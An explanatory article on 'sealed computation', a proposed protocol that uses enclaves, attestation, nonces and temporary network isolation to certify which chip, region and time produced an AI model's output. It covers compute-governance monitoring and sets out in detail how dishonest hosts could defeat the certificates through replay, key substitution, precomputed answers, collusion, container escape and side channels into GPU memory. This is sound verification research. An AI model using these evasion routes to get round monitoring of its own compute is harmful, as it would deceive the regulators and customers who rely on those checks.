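# Sealed computation: tying AI outputs to the chips that produced them

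## What it means to tie an AI output to a chip

Sealed computation is a proposed protocol for proving that an AI output came from a particular chip, within a known period and region, without revealing the software that produced it. For example, a company in Lisbon that pays to use a language model might send a prompt and receive an answer from the host, the organisation that operates the machine. The host says that a specific GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models) in a Portuguese data centre computed the answer. The company cannot confirm this from the text, because the same words could have come from an older chip, a data centre on another continent, or a competitor's model that the host queried over the internet. A serial number printed under the answer would not prove it either, because the host could have supplied a false one.

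The protocol places a small trusted program, the embassy, on the host's machine. The embassy cuts off the AI software (the workload) from the outside world before the workload can read the prompt, records a hash of the output before contact resumes, and signs a record of the session.

*Sealed Computation: Towards Low-Friction Proof of Locality*, the post in which Paul Bricman of Noema Research sets out the scheme, lists four claims that a host should be able to prove about an output:

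- The workload generated it during a stated time period.
- The workload generated it in a stated geographical region.
- The workload generated it using a stated, unique chip.
- Appropriate monitoring covered the workload while it ran.

The first three claims are upper bounds. The period runs from sealing to unsealing, but the workload may have been idle for most of it. The chip claim means that the workload used *at most* the hardware inside the boundary, so a workload that returned a fixed string without using the GPU would receive the same certificate. The claim does not cover the model's training, which happened long before the prompt arrived. The user learns that no outside machine helped with this prompt once the workload could read it.

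Bricman wants hosts to join a consortium voluntarily, so the design has to ask little of them. Hosts can keep their inference software secret, and their workloads can connect to the internet by default. A workload needs an extra interface only if its host wants certificates. Certificates are meant to add negligible overhead, but the post reports no measurement of it. Because the software is secret, an outsider cannot check an output by rerunning the program and comparing results. The protocol also cannot isolate workloads permanently, since they can connect to the internet by default, so the seal has to go on before a single request and come off after it.

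One problem the protocol addresses is that a host can lie about which chip produced an output. The host might send prompts to cheaper hardware to save money, or break a contract that requires processing to stay in one country, and the customer is unlikely to notice. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, start from a question that computer scientists posed in 1991, how one reliable PC could check a group of supercomputers running unreliable software. They argue that the question matters more now that so much computation happens on rented or remote machines. They focus on whether a result is correct, which is a separate question from where it was produced, since a host can return a correct answer from the wrong country or a bad answer from the chip it named.

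The other problem is the use of AI chips outside a licence, an export rule or a declared purpose. A licence might permit a chip in one country but not another, or an agreement between states might restrict what a declared data centre may run. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives examples of rules for such an agreement, including a whitelist of AI systems that have passed standard evaluations and a blacklist of uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, from the same working draft, describes the setting as an agreement between rival states, similar to arms control. Inspectors would want to match work to hardware, and they could compare a signed record of a chip's identity, a time and a region with the declaration. Such a record would help much less with a chip whose operator never asks for a certificate.

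### The tools, on a one-word answer

The protocol combines standard computer security components. Suppose the Lisbon company asks for a greeting and the completion is the single word "hello".

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. In hexadecimal, its hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and its hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so once a workload has sent the hash of its answer, it cannot later substitute a different answer that matches. The hash does not hide a short answer, though, because anyone can hash a list of common words and look for a match.

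A *digital signature* ties data to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone can check that signature with the public key. The check fails if even one bit of the message changes. If the embassy signs the hash of "hello" together with a time and a chip number, the company can verify that the holder of the embassy's private key signed exactly that record. The signature doesn't show whether the time and chip number are true, which depends on the program that holds the key.

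*Public-key encryption* uses a similar pair of keys to keep messages secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only someone with the private key can decrypt it. The company can encrypt its prompt so that the workload needs a second key to read it, and the embassy withholds that key until the seal is in place.

A public key is just a long number, so a dishonest host could send one it made up. A *certificate* is a signed record that a key belongs to a particular device or organisation. In a *certificate chain*, the chip's manufacturer uses its root key to sign an intermediate key, then uses the intermediate key to sign the chip's own key. The company checks each signature until it reaches the root key, which it must already trust.

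The host could also save a genuine signed record of yesterday's "hello" and send it again today. To prevent this, the company sends a *nonce* with each request, a random number it uses only once, such as 80,417 (real ones are far longer). It accepts only a signed record that contains that nonce.

All of this fails if the host, which runs the machine, can read the embassy's private key or rewrite its code. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), or enclave, is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter its contents. Intel's SGX protects an individual program, or part of one, in this way. A *confidential virtual machine* is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, and Intel's TDX is one technology for building it. Enclaves for AI are already a commercial product. *Tinfoil* (Sloan,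 2026) describes a company of the same name that runs AI models inside them. In sealed computation, the embassy and the workload share one enclave. The embassy has operating-system privileges, and the workload runs beneath it in a container, a software package with restricted rights.

*Measured boot* produces a fingerprint of the software that a machine started. Each stage hashes the next one before handing over control: the firmware hashes the bootloader, the bootloader hashes the kernel (the core of the operating system), and so on up to the embassy. The hashes go into a register that software can extend but cannot set to a value of its choice, often in a separate security chip, the trusted platform module (TPM). Write H for the hash function, R for the register and m for the hash of the next component. The rule for extending the register is then

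R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The final value depends on every component and on their order, so a host that slips an altered embassy into the sequence ends up with a different number. These hashes are the *measurements*, and a verifier compares them with reference values for the approved software. Bricman sees a weakness here. A host with control of the machine could make the TPM report the expected values while it interferes with the operating system, and for that reason the protocol needs a TEE as well as measured boot.

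In *attestation*, the hardware uses a manufacturer-certified key to sign the measurements and the nonce together. In the "hello" case, the company checks that the certificate chain ends at the manufacturer's root key, the signature is valid, the nonce is 80,417, and the measurements match the published embassy. GPUs have their own attestation procedures. Bricman concedes that researchers have repeatedly found flaws in TEEs.

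Even if every check passes, an attested machine with an internet connection may be running the approved embassy next to a workload that forwards the prompt to another data centre and gets "hello" back from there. The seal has to prevent this, because the attestation would still be genuine even though the answer came from elsewhere.

### The 2019 definition

The term "sealed computation" is older than the AI proposal. Abdullah, Freiling and colleagues (2019) used it in *Sealed Computation* for a way of making cloud computing trustworthy. Their example is car insurance with premiums that depend on driving behaviour. A device in the car sends location, speed, acceleration and cornering data to a rented cloud machine, where a software firm's program uses the data to rank the driver. The drivers want to keep the raw data from both the insurer and the cloud provider, the software firm wants to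 keep its code secret, and everybody wants assurance that the cloud provider changes neither the data nor the code. A tamper-resistant computing device can deny the cloud provider access to both, but Abdullah and colleagues observe that everybody must then trust the device's maker instead.

In their definition a party A provides a physical container C, and a party B places software M inside it. B *seals* M within C if four requirements hold:

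- **Sealing:** afterwards neither A nor B can access the code or data of M, apart from changes that its interface allows.
- **Attestation:** while M runs, and as long as A is honest, C can provide evidence that it is running B's software. The evidence is unique to that sealing, so a changed program, a changed container or a second sealing of the same pair gives different evidence.
- **Black-box:** nobody, A and B included, learns anything about the internal state of M beyond what the interface gives away.
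- **Tamper-resistance:** any use of M outside the interface terminates M and destroys C, so that nobody can retrieve code or data from it.

The attestation requirement holds only "as long as A is honest". Outsiders cannot verify that the container does any of this, and a dishonest A could build one with a back door. Abdullah and colleagues therefore add an auditor, who checks the software against its specification and inspects the container, including its hardware, before the system starts. The software firm and the container's maker watch the auditor to make sure that the inspection adds no hidden function. The auditor and the maker can each embed a private key in the container, which lets outsiders check the evidence without relying on the maker alone. The auditor and the maker must both be present when the system starts and for every restart, maintenance job or change.

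The scheme then holds under the condition

AP ∨ (SCP ∧ ASP)

where each name stands for "this party is honest", ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and". AP is the auditing party, SCP the provider of the sealed container and ASP the provider of the application software. An honest auditor rejects a faulty program or container, and the system never starts. If the auditor is dishonest, the condition requires the other two to be honest, in which case both products were sound to begin with and their makers prevent the auditor from tampering. The cloud provider does not appear in the formula at all. A corrupt auditor together with a corrupt container maker does defeat the scheme.

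The argument is conceptual, and Abdullah and colleagues acknowledge that it is far from practice. Finished chips are hard to inspect, and a program's size and complexity limit how thoroughly anyone can verify it. They also knew of no trusted-computing product that let parties that distrust each other embed their own attestation credentials in one container.

### The proposal for AI inference

Bricman published the AI version on LessWrong, a forum that carries much AI safety research, no later than the end of 2025. It is part of a larger programme at Noema Research. *Reverse engineering the memory layout of GPU inference*, a companion post by Bricman, describes that programme as "virtual diplomacy". Monitoring programs, or virtual embassies, would run inside AI deployments and let outsiders find out, for instance, how much autonomous hacking an organisation had sold to customers in one jurisdiction.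 The protocol's word "embassy" comes from this programme, which also explains why the list of claims includes monitoring, something a customer worried only about an output's origin would hardly need.

The companion post also reports the main experiment behind the monitoring claim. To monitor secret software, an embassy must first locate the model's parts in GPU memory, such as its parameters, output scores and cache of earlier tokens. The experiment recorded patterns of memory access and used them to predict what each 4-kilobyte page of memory held. A full record would have been far too large, and even an exact running summary of 60 features per page could take up about 10 gigabytes on an 80-gigabyte GPU, so the GPU kept compact approximate counts. A small neural network, trained on about 1,000 automatically generated inference runs, then classified 95% of pages correctly in runs it had not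 seen. Always guessing the most common type of content gives about 33%, and random guessing about 7%.

That is a good result for locating things, but the experiment did not try to measure how much of a dangerous capability a model has used. The post leaves both lower overhead and robustness against an interfering host to future work. Of the four claims, monitoring has the weakest support so far. Bricman also worries that if every certificate carried a capability reading, someone could adjust prompts until the reading fell. In a variant of the protocol, the embassy would therefore confirm only that it had updated its meters, and an authorised party would read them later.

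The two proposals both use isolation and attestation, but they guard against different threats. In the 2019 scheme, an auditor has read the program's code, and the seal protects the program and its data from the people around it for as long as it runs. In Bricman's protocol, the workload itself is untrusted. No outsider reads its code, and the seal prevents it from getting outside help during a single request. Auditors would instead examine the embassy and its operating system, whose source code would be public. Bricman has no counterpart to the 2019 auditor for checking the hardware, and assumes that the chip is neither malicious nor corrupted.

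In hardware security, *sealing* usually means encrypting stored data so that only a particular machine, or a machine in a particular state, can decrypt it, which differs from both meanings above. Abdullah and colleagues credit Morris with defining sealed storage in 1973. SGX provides this function because an enclave retains nothing of its own when it stops. Secret Network's *Sealing*, a documentation page from a blockchain project, describes how an enclave encrypts its signing key with a key derived from the processor and stores the result outside the enclave, where only the same system can decrypt it. *Loose SEAL* reports that TDX lacks this function and demonstrates a way to provide it with a helper program in SGX. Unsealing a workload means restoring its connections rather than decrypting data. An embassy might well want both kinds of sealing, since if it lost its signing key at every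 restart, it would have to create a new one and have users verify it again.

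## The protocol step by step

Bricman's protocol depends on the order of events. The workload gets the key to the prompt only after it has lost its outside connection, and it gets the connection back only after it has committed to its answer.

### The messages

Call the prompt x, the answer y and the nonce n, with H for a hash function as before. The workload has a public key, W. The embassy has published another public key, S, ahead of time for what Bricman calls a sealing session. A user who does not need a certificate encrypts x to W alone, and the workload answers as usual. A user who wants a certificate starts a longer exchange:

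1. The user encrypts x and n jointly to W and S, so that the workload cannot read them without the embassy's help, and sends the result, c, to the workload.
2. The workload asks the embassy to seal it and to supply the missing key.
3. The embassy cuts all of the workload's connections except the channel between the two of them. It then releases the key, along with a signed statement A₁ = Sign(n, t₁, place, chip, measurements), where t₁ is the time of sealing.
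4. The workload decrypts x, computes y, and sends H(y) to the embassy with a request to unseal it.
5. The embassy reconnects the workload and gives it another signed statement, A₂ = Sign(n, H(y), t₂, place, chip, measurements), where t₂ is the time of unsealing.
6. The workload sends the user y, A₁ and A₂, which together make up the inference certificate.

The order and content of the messages come from Bricman's post, which describes them in prose without symbols. How the embassy blocks connections, how it reads a chip number and how it establishes the time and place are separate problems.

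Take the Lisbon company again, which asks for a greeting with the nonce 80,417. The times and the chip number are invented.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:03:02.10 | The company sends c to the host's machine |
| 14:03:04.00 | The embassy seals the workload, releases the key and signs A₁: nonce 80,417, this time, Portugal, chip G-5521, measurements |
| 14:03:04.70 | The workload sends the embassy a hash beginning 2cf24dba |
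| 14:03:04.85 | The embassy unseals the workload and signs A₂: the same nonce, chip and place, the new time, the hash, measurements |
| 14:03:05.00 | The company receives "hello", A₁ and A₂ |

The company checks both signatures, looks for 80,417 in both statements, and compares the measurements with the published values for the approved embassy. It also hashes "hello" and gets a value that begins 2cf24dba. If the host had changed the answer to "Hello" on the way, the hash would begin 185f8db3 and the company would reject the answer. If all the checks pass, the company concludes that "hello" came from inside a boundary that contained chip G-5521, some time in the 0.85 seconds between sealing and unsealing.

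The host held c for almost two seconds before it requested the seal. The host could not read c, so it would have gained nothing by holding it longer, even for a week.

### What each element prevents

Joint encryption keeps the prompt unreadable until the connections are down. If the company encrypted its prompt to W alone, the workload could read it on arrival, forward it to a data centre on another continent, and have "hello" back by 14:03:03.50. It could then request a seal from the embassy, wait briefly inside, and commit to the word it had already received. Every check would pass.

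The commitment prevents the same cheat at the other end. If the embassy reconnected the workload without first taking H(y), the workload could leave the seal with a readable prompt, get its answer from abroad, and attach two genuine statements to it. Bricman's post makes both points, but it does not mention that the embassy should accept only one hash per session. Otherwise, a workload could commit to a hundred candidate answers and, after unsealing, ask a stronger model outside to choose among them.

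The nonce stops the host from replaying an old certificate. Timestamps alone would not, because they cannot separate two sessions that fall close together. If another customer had asked for a greeting ten seconds earlier, the host could send that customer's certificate to the Lisbon company without running anything. Real nonces have to be long because short ones repeat. With only 100,000 possible values, there is an even chance that two of about 370 requests share a nonce.

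The measurements guard against an embassy that has been altered to sign statements without sealing anything. The company knows from its own clock that it sent c at 14:03:02.10 and had the answer 2.9 seconds later, so the embassy's timestamps only narrow that period. Someone who reads the certificate a month later has no such clock reading and relies entirely on the embassy for the timing.

### Three attacks on careless key handling

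Bricman says little about the keys in the post and does not discuss the attacks below. They come from a separate analysis of what an implementation would have to get right.

The host could create its own session key and publish it as the embassy's. It would then decrypt the company's request, read x and n, and buy an answer elsewhere. Next it would re-encrypt x and n under the embassy's real key and run a normal sealed session with the bought answer already in the workload's memory. The company would receive genuine statements containing the right nonce. In Bricman's description, the user compares measurements when the response arrives. To stop this attack, the user must also check, before sending anything, an attestation showing that the approved embassy holds the private half of S.

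A second weakness appears if the "missing key" is that private half itself. The workload would still have it after unsealing and could read the next prompt that anyone encrypted to S. So either S must serve for a single session, or the embassy must release something that opens only one message. Splitting a key achieves this. The company encrypts x and n with a random key k, splits k into k₁ and k₂ such that

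k = k₁ ⊕ k₂

The key k equals k₁ ⊕ k₂, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. For example, if k₁ is 1011 and k₂ is 0110, then k is 1101. Someone who has only k₁ learns nothing about k, since each of the sixteen possible values of k₂ would give a different k. The string k₁ is encrypted to W and k₂ to S, and the embassy releases only k₂.

The third attack uses two sessions. In the first, the workload gets the key, reads x, commits to rubbish and unseals. The host discards that certificate, has another data centre compute y, loads y into the workload and starts again with the same request. If the embassy releases the same key and signs the same nonce twice, the company receives a valid certificate for an outsourced answer. The embassy must therefore release each key only once. The host might also repeat the session on another machine with its own genuine embassy,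 after re-encrypting x and n for it. The nonce does not prevent this, because the workload has read it and can supply it again. If each statement also contained a hash of c, the company could confirm that the session had used the exact message it sent.

### Why a passing certificate rules out outside help

With those repairs, the argument for the protocol is short. Let s stand for everything inside the boundary at the moment of sealing, including the program, the model's weights and any stored files. If the embassy works as intended and all the checks pass, then

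y = f(x, s)

where f is some computation that took place inside the boundary between t₁ and t₂. Nobody on the host's side could read x before t₁, so nobody could tailor s to it. Nothing entered between t₁ and t₂. The workload had fixed y before it could communicate again, and the nonce ties all of this to the user's request. Every step that depended on x therefore happened inside. Bricman gives this reasoning informally, and the formula only restates it.

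The formula puts no limit on what s contains. The model's weights come from training on other chips, so s has to include results from elsewhere, but it could also include a table of ready-made answers. Abdullah and colleagues warn that sealing in their own scheme "does not guarantee anything before sealing takes place", which is one reason they have an auditor read the program beforehand. No outsider reads the workload in Bricman's protocol, which relies instead on the premise that the host's side does not know x in advance.

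### Guessable prompts

The greeting in the worked example is a poor prompt by this standard, because a host can easily predict that someone will ask for a greeting and can prepare "hello" on any chip.

The same approach works on a larger scale. Suppose a host uses undeclared hardware to answer the million most common prompts and stores each answer in 2 kilobytes. The table takes up 2 gigabytes, a small part of an 80-gigabyte GPU's memory. If those prompts make up 5% of certified requests, then 5% of the certificates can cover answers that other chips computed, and no check will fail. Even when requests are encrypted, the host can see who sent each one, when, and (unless the user pads the message) roughly how long it is, all of which helps the host guess the prompt.

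Adding a random string to the prompt does not fix this. The full prompt becomes impossible to guess, but the workload can ignore the random part and look up an answer to the rest. The unpredictable part has to affect the answer, as it does when a user asks for a summary of an unpublished document or a translation of a passage written that morning.

Many prompts are only partly predictable. A lawyer might send a 50-page public statute followed by one new question. Inference servers routinely save intermediate results for text that many prompts share, to avoid processing it again. A host could compute those results for the statute on another chip and load them before the seal. The certificate would then cover only the work that depended on the question, perhaps a small fraction of the total.

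Ordinary use gives the premise away in several other ways:

- A customer gets an uncertified answer, doubts it, and sends the same prompt again with a request for a certificate. The host has known the prompt since the first attempt.
- An evaluator sends questions from a public test set.
- A long conversation resends its earlier turns with each new message, so only the newest message can be secret.
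- The user types into a web page that the host supplies. The page sees the text before encrypting it and could pass it on.

AI agents that search the web or call other programs need outside information in the middle of a task, so the protocol would have to split the task into a series of sealed sessions, with search results arriving between them. The workload could then query an outside model between sessions and receive the answer as a "search result". Unless the user or the embassy controls what enters between sessions, the certificates cover the individual steps but cannot show that the whole task ran without help.

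### When the user cooperates with the host

A user who wants to deceive others can give up the secrecy by telling the host the prompt in advance. Suppose a host owns an undeclared cluster abroad, and one of its customers is its own subsidiary. On Monday the subsidiary tells the host which prompt it will send. The cluster computes the answer overnight, and the host loads the prompt and answer into the workload on chip G-5521. On Tuesday the subsidiary sends the prompt in the proper encrypted form, and the workload looks up the answer. The embassy has worked correctly and its statements are true, yet chip G-5521 did almost none of the computation.

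A user can do much the same without the host's help. The user puts a text from another source in the prompt, with an instruction to repeat it word for word. The workload outputs the text, and the user receives a certificate that associates it with chip G-5521. The user could then present the text as the chip's output, or make it look as if the host had generated something harmful. In Bricman's description, the embassy signs the nonce and the hash of the output but nothing that identifies the prompt, so a third party who sees the certificate cannot tell that the text was in the prompt.

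Bricman's post does not discuss collusion. The user it describes wants confidence in the result and has no reason to fake it. Abdullah and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption, that the party supplying the data is always honest, because a cloud service cannot force it to supply true data. This assumption is reasonable for a customer buying a service, but much less so for a licence holder whose customers may share its interest in hiding where the work was done.

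### Whom the certificate convinces

The certificate can convince a user who made up the prompt, kept it secret, and verified the embassy's key before sending it. This user knows that nobody on the host's side had the prompt earlier. The certificate does not record that fact, so someone who sees only the certificate cannot learn it.

A regulator who did not choose the input is in the same position as the stranger. If the hardware and the embassy are sound, the regulator learns that a program inside a boundary containing chip G-5521 committed to an output with a certain hash during a certain period, but not that the work behind the output took place there. Supplying the nonce would not help, because a fresh nonce shows only that the session was recent. The colluding parties could still have chosen the prompt months ago.

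Recording the input would help with part of the problem. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which a TEE commits to each private input as

σ_in = Sign(Hash(input), nonce)

and then signs a further hash that covers the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the input commitment, a commitment to the model, and the output. A regulator can recompute the hashes of anything it has access to and compare them with the signed values. If Bricman's embassy did the same, users could no longer hide a "repeat this text" instruction from a regulator that was entitled to see the prompt. The input commitment would not show when the host first learned the prompt, so it would not expose the subsidiary's scheme.

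The commitment to the model is more useful against that scheme. A regulator who knows that a particular, examined program produced the output can rule out a table of stored answers. But someone must have examined the program, which Bricman's protocol does not require.

The regulator could also send its own prompts as a user, and its certificates would be as valid as any other user's. But the host can see which requests ask for a seal, because they arrive encrypted to S as well as W. The host could keep one declared chip for those requests and serve all other traffic from elsewhere. The regulator could detect this with test prompts only if it could demand certificates for ordinary traffic too, or if so many customers asked for certificates that one chip could not keep up.

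*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a different protocol, in which the operator gives the regulator signed hashes of its records as it goes along but keeps the records. The regulator later picks some records at random, and the operator has to enter them into a secure environment for recomputation. If 1% of the records were false, 300 random checks would find at least one about 95% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. Recomputation shows whether the declared program gives the recorded output for the recorded input. It would not catch the subsidiary if the cluster abroad had run the same model, because the recomputed output would still match the record.

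### At most this hardware

Bricman acknowledges that the certificate sets only an upper bound on hardware and time, even when the user is honest and the prompt is secret, because the workload may have sat idle or returned a stored string.

In the example, the upper bound is loose. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so it could do at most about 8.5 × 10¹⁴ in 0.85 seconds. A language model with 30 billion parameters needs around 6 × 10¹⁰ operations to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). The session was therefore long enough to produce about 14,000 tokens, but the answer was one word. The certificate rules out a prompt-specific computation above this bound, but not a smaller one, such as running a tiny model on the machine's ordinary processor.

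The protocol gives a useful answer to a customer who suspects that the host passes prompts to a competitor's model, provided that the prompts are hard to predict. It cannot show a customer who paid for a large model on an expensive chip that the host ran that model, because a cheaper model on the same machine would earn an identical certificate. The basic protocol also does not keep data in one country, since the workload still has the prompt after unsealing and can send it anywhere. For that purpose, Bricman offers a stricter seal that resets the workload's memory to its earlier state.

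Large models often run on several GPUs at once, which complicates the chip claim. All of those GPUs must be inside the boundary, and the certificate can attribute the output only to the group. If the boundary holds eight chips, the user cannot tell whether all eight took part or only one.

Research on small devices shows how a verifier can get more than an upper bound. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices under Full Software Compromise* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) describes VAPE, a system that addresses a weakness of attestation. A valid attestation shows that certain software is in a device's memory, but not that the software ran, finished, or produced the output in question. Malware could also have changed the software between running and checking. An earlier design called SMART attested the software and then started it, which guaranteed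 only that execution began. VAPE runs the software first and attests afterwards, and the device can produce a valid proof only if the run finished and nothing interfered with the code or its output.

In VAPE the verifier specifies the software in its request, so the proof would fail for a different program, such as one that returned a stored string. A verifier who has read the program can also see whether it gets help from another machine. Bricman's user cannot read the program and relies instead on the seal's isolation, which keeps help out but cannot show how much work went on inside. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) uses this kind of proof for neural networks and also requires the device to create the proof only after receiving the verifier's challenge. The nonce serves a similar purpose in Bricman's protocol.

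Measuring activity might tighten the bound without revealing the program. An embassy that counted memory accesses, as in the experiment in *Reverse engineering the memory layout of GPU inference*, could detect that the GPU had been idle while the workload was supposedly computing its answer. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) proposes TEE-based certificates that third parties can verify and that can include a computation's energy use as well as its location. Returning a stored string would use very little energy. A host could still defeat both measurements by running a model for show while the workload returned the stored string, because neither measurement proves that the activity led to the answer.

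### Cost, implementation and proof

The cryptography probably meets Bricman's goal of negligible overhead, since encrypting a prompt and signing two short statements takes very little time compared with running a large model. The overhead could be higher if each statement needed a new hardware attestation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* treats attestation as the high-overhead step and shares one attestation among many outputs. It arranges their hashes in a tree, where each level hashes the one below, and attests only the top hash.

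The seal may reduce performance more than the signatures do, which the post doesn't mention. Inference servers normally process many users' requests at once and admit new ones as others finish, but a sealed workload cannot admit new requests. The host could dedicate a copy of the model to each certified request, which wastes most of the chip's capacity, or seal a batch of requests together, which makes everyone wait for the longest answer. Users would also lose the word-by-word display, because the workload must commit to the complete answer before it can send any of it. If a reply took 40 seconds to generate, the user would see an empty screen until it was finished.

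As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an implementation of the protocol or a formal proof of its security. The post contains no code. According to the post, Noema Research is working towards a service that would make it the first host in the planned consortium. The memory experiment tested one component of the monitoring but did not test the sealing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use. Fifteen rest on technology already in commercial production, though their assurance and resistance to attack vary substantially. Ansari concludes that none of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

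A proof would first need a precise definition of cheating, because nobody can tell from an answer where it came from. Using the formula above, one could say that a host cheats successfully if the user accepts an answer that is not of the form f(x, s), with s fixed before the host's side could read x and f computed inside the seal. The proof would then have to show that the chance of this is no greater than the combined chances of breaking the encryption, forging a signature, finding two outputs with the same hash, repeating a nonce, or getting information through the seal. Cryptographers have well-understood estimates for the first four, but the last depends on the embassy's code and the machine underneath it. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues completed a proof of this kind for VAPE, using automated checks of the hardware design, on processors with a few kilobytes of memory and no operating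 system. Bricman's embassy has to control a full operating system and a GPU, which makes such a proof far harder.

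## How the computation is isolated

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives an everyday example of the gap the seal has to close. A user runs a personal AI agent in an attested Amazon enclave, but the agent reaches its language model through Anthropic's API, so each prompt leaves the enclave and each answer comes from outside it.

### Three settings

Bricman distinguishes three settings of the seal:

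| Setting | What it stops | How the embassy could do it | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inward | Information entering during the session | Block inbound connections | The hardware inside the boundary produced the output |
| Weak outward | Information leaving during the session | Block outbound connections | Outsiders could not get the prompt from the workload before unsealing |
| Strong outward | Information from the session ever leaving | Block outbound connections, then reset memory to a snapshot taken just before sealing | An untrusted workload did not keep or pass on what it read |

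A proof of locality needs the inward setting, in which the embassy blocks only inbound traffic. The workload could still send the Lisbon company's prompt abroad, but it could not receive the answer before it had to commit to its own.

Blocking only outbound traffic would not guarantee that the output used at most the hardware inside. Outsiders cannot answer a prompt they have not seen, but their machines could still send in results that do not depend on the prompt. They could also send in a finished answer if the user had told the host the prompt. In practice the embassy would probably block both directions, because most internet connections fail when replies cannot return. A dishonest host would then have to get the prompt out and the answer in.

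The strong outward setting is meant to protect secrets. Bricman's example is a model that works with sensitive knowledge so that researchers can study its dangerous capabilities. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach in an earlier system, Ryoan, which runs untrusted data-processing services in SGX enclaves, restricts their outside connections, and resets every sandbox after each request.

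Bricman does not explain how the answer reaches the user after a reset, when the workload no longer has it. The embassy would have to keep the answer, encrypt it and send it, because a workload that did the encryption could hide the prompt in the message in a form the host could read. The host should not see the certificate either, because a workload could try about a million slightly different wordings of its answer until the hash began with 20 bits of the prompt, revealing them to anyone who saw the hash.

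### What each layer protects

The outer layer is the confidential virtual machine. On an ordinary rented machine, the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines and shares the hardware among them) can read and change everything in a customer's memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, notes that cloud companies respond with background checks and access audits, but these don't limit what the hypervisor can do. SEV-SNP encrypts the memory with keys the hypervisor never has, and the hardware detects tampering. AMD's earlier versions also encrypted memory, but a hypervisor could still replace a page with an old copy, as *Cabin* (Mei, Xia and colleagues, 2024) explains. SEV-SNP adds a table that records which virtual machine owns each page, and the processor checks the table on access.

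This layer keeps the host away from the embassy's keys. Confidential Containers, an open-source project, builds on it for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. *Confidential Containers Self-assessment* (Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum, 2024) describes how the project puts each pod, a group of containers that run together, in its own confidential virtual machine. The host still has to send management commands to a program inside the virtual machine, so a policy there checks each command and can refuse it. For AI workloads, NVIDIA connects the GPU directly to the confidential virtual machine.

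The project protects a workload from its host. Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum state that it does not protect confidential data from an adversary inside the TEE. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also excludes malicious software supplied by the model's provider, applications that log their users' data, side channels (information that leaks through timing, power use or similar effects) and physical attacks. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* leaves applications to secure their own network connections. Sealed computation has to handle a workload that may be working with the host, a case these designs exclude.

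In Bricman's design, only the container separates the workload from the embassy. Containers on one machine share its kernel, and *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on starting virtual machines quickly, warns that a single kernel flaw can compromise every customer on a server. Cloud services such as AWS Lambda therefore give each customer a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Confidential Containers separates pods in the same way, but this does not help the embassy, which shares a virtual machine and its kernel with the workload.

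A workload that escaped its container could take the embassy's signing key or keep a connection open throughout the session. The boot measurements would still match, since they describe the software loaded at boot. The host can also read the embassy's public source code and practise the escape on its own machines. Bricman relies on established container security practices and outside audits to prevent escapes. Moving the embassy to a separate virtual machine would not solve the problem, because the workload would then have its own kernel and could contact the hypervisor directly.

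Mei and colleagues suggest a stronger barrier that uses the four privilege levels SEV-SNP offers inside one virtual machine. Their system, Cabin, runs untrusted programs with less privilege than the operating system. A small trusted kernel at the same level as the programs filters their requests before passing them on. Cabin slowed two sets of processor benchmarks by about 5% and 10%. Thijsman and colleagues instead run each party's code in a WebAssembly sandbox, where a program can use only the connections it has been explicitly given. The parties agree on a list of permitted connections, which becomes part of the attestation and cannot change while the machine runs. The slowdown ranged from negligible to about twofold, depending on how irregularly a program used memory. But a temporary seal would need a list that changes, and hosts would have to port their inference software to WebAssembly,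 whereas Bricman wants them to be able to use the software they already have.

Another option is to let outsiders read the workload's code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes an enclave program that all parties can audit and that loads the secret model as data. The program communicates only through one predefined tunnel, so an embassy would have a single connection to close. Auditors could also check that the program does not attack the embassy. This option would require the host to publish its inference code, which Bricman wants to avoid.

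### Ways around a blocked network

A host can get information to a program without a network connection. Edgeless Systems' *confidential containers* describes the policy used by Contrast, a product based on Confidential Containers. The policy lists the commands the host may send and the checksums of the expected software. It forbids the host to send data to a container's standard input, the channel for typed text. But Edgeless Systems acknowledges that the policy does not check the integrity of attached storage other than the container's main volume. If the host could change a file there during a session, the workload could read an answer from it, so the embassy would have to disconnect or freeze all such storage before releasing the key.

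Data can also reach the workload through the GPU. Data-centre network cards can write directly into GPU memory, bypassing the operating system, so a firewall would not stop them and the embassy has to revoke their access separately. Other programs on the same GPU could leave data where the workload can read it. Giving one virtual machine the whole GPU keeps other customers out, but the embassy still has to stop any other containers in that machine from using the GPU.

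Leftover data in GPU memory is mainly a problem for strong outward sealing. Resetting the container's ordinary memory does not clear the GPU, which may still hold the prompt, the answer and the cache of earlier tokens. The workload could also hide the prompt in the model's weights by changing a few bits, so the embassy would have to make the weights read-only or reload them. An H100's connection to its host can carry at most about 64 gigabytes per second, so refilling its 80 gigabytes of memory takes at least 1.25 seconds, longer than the whole "hello" session.

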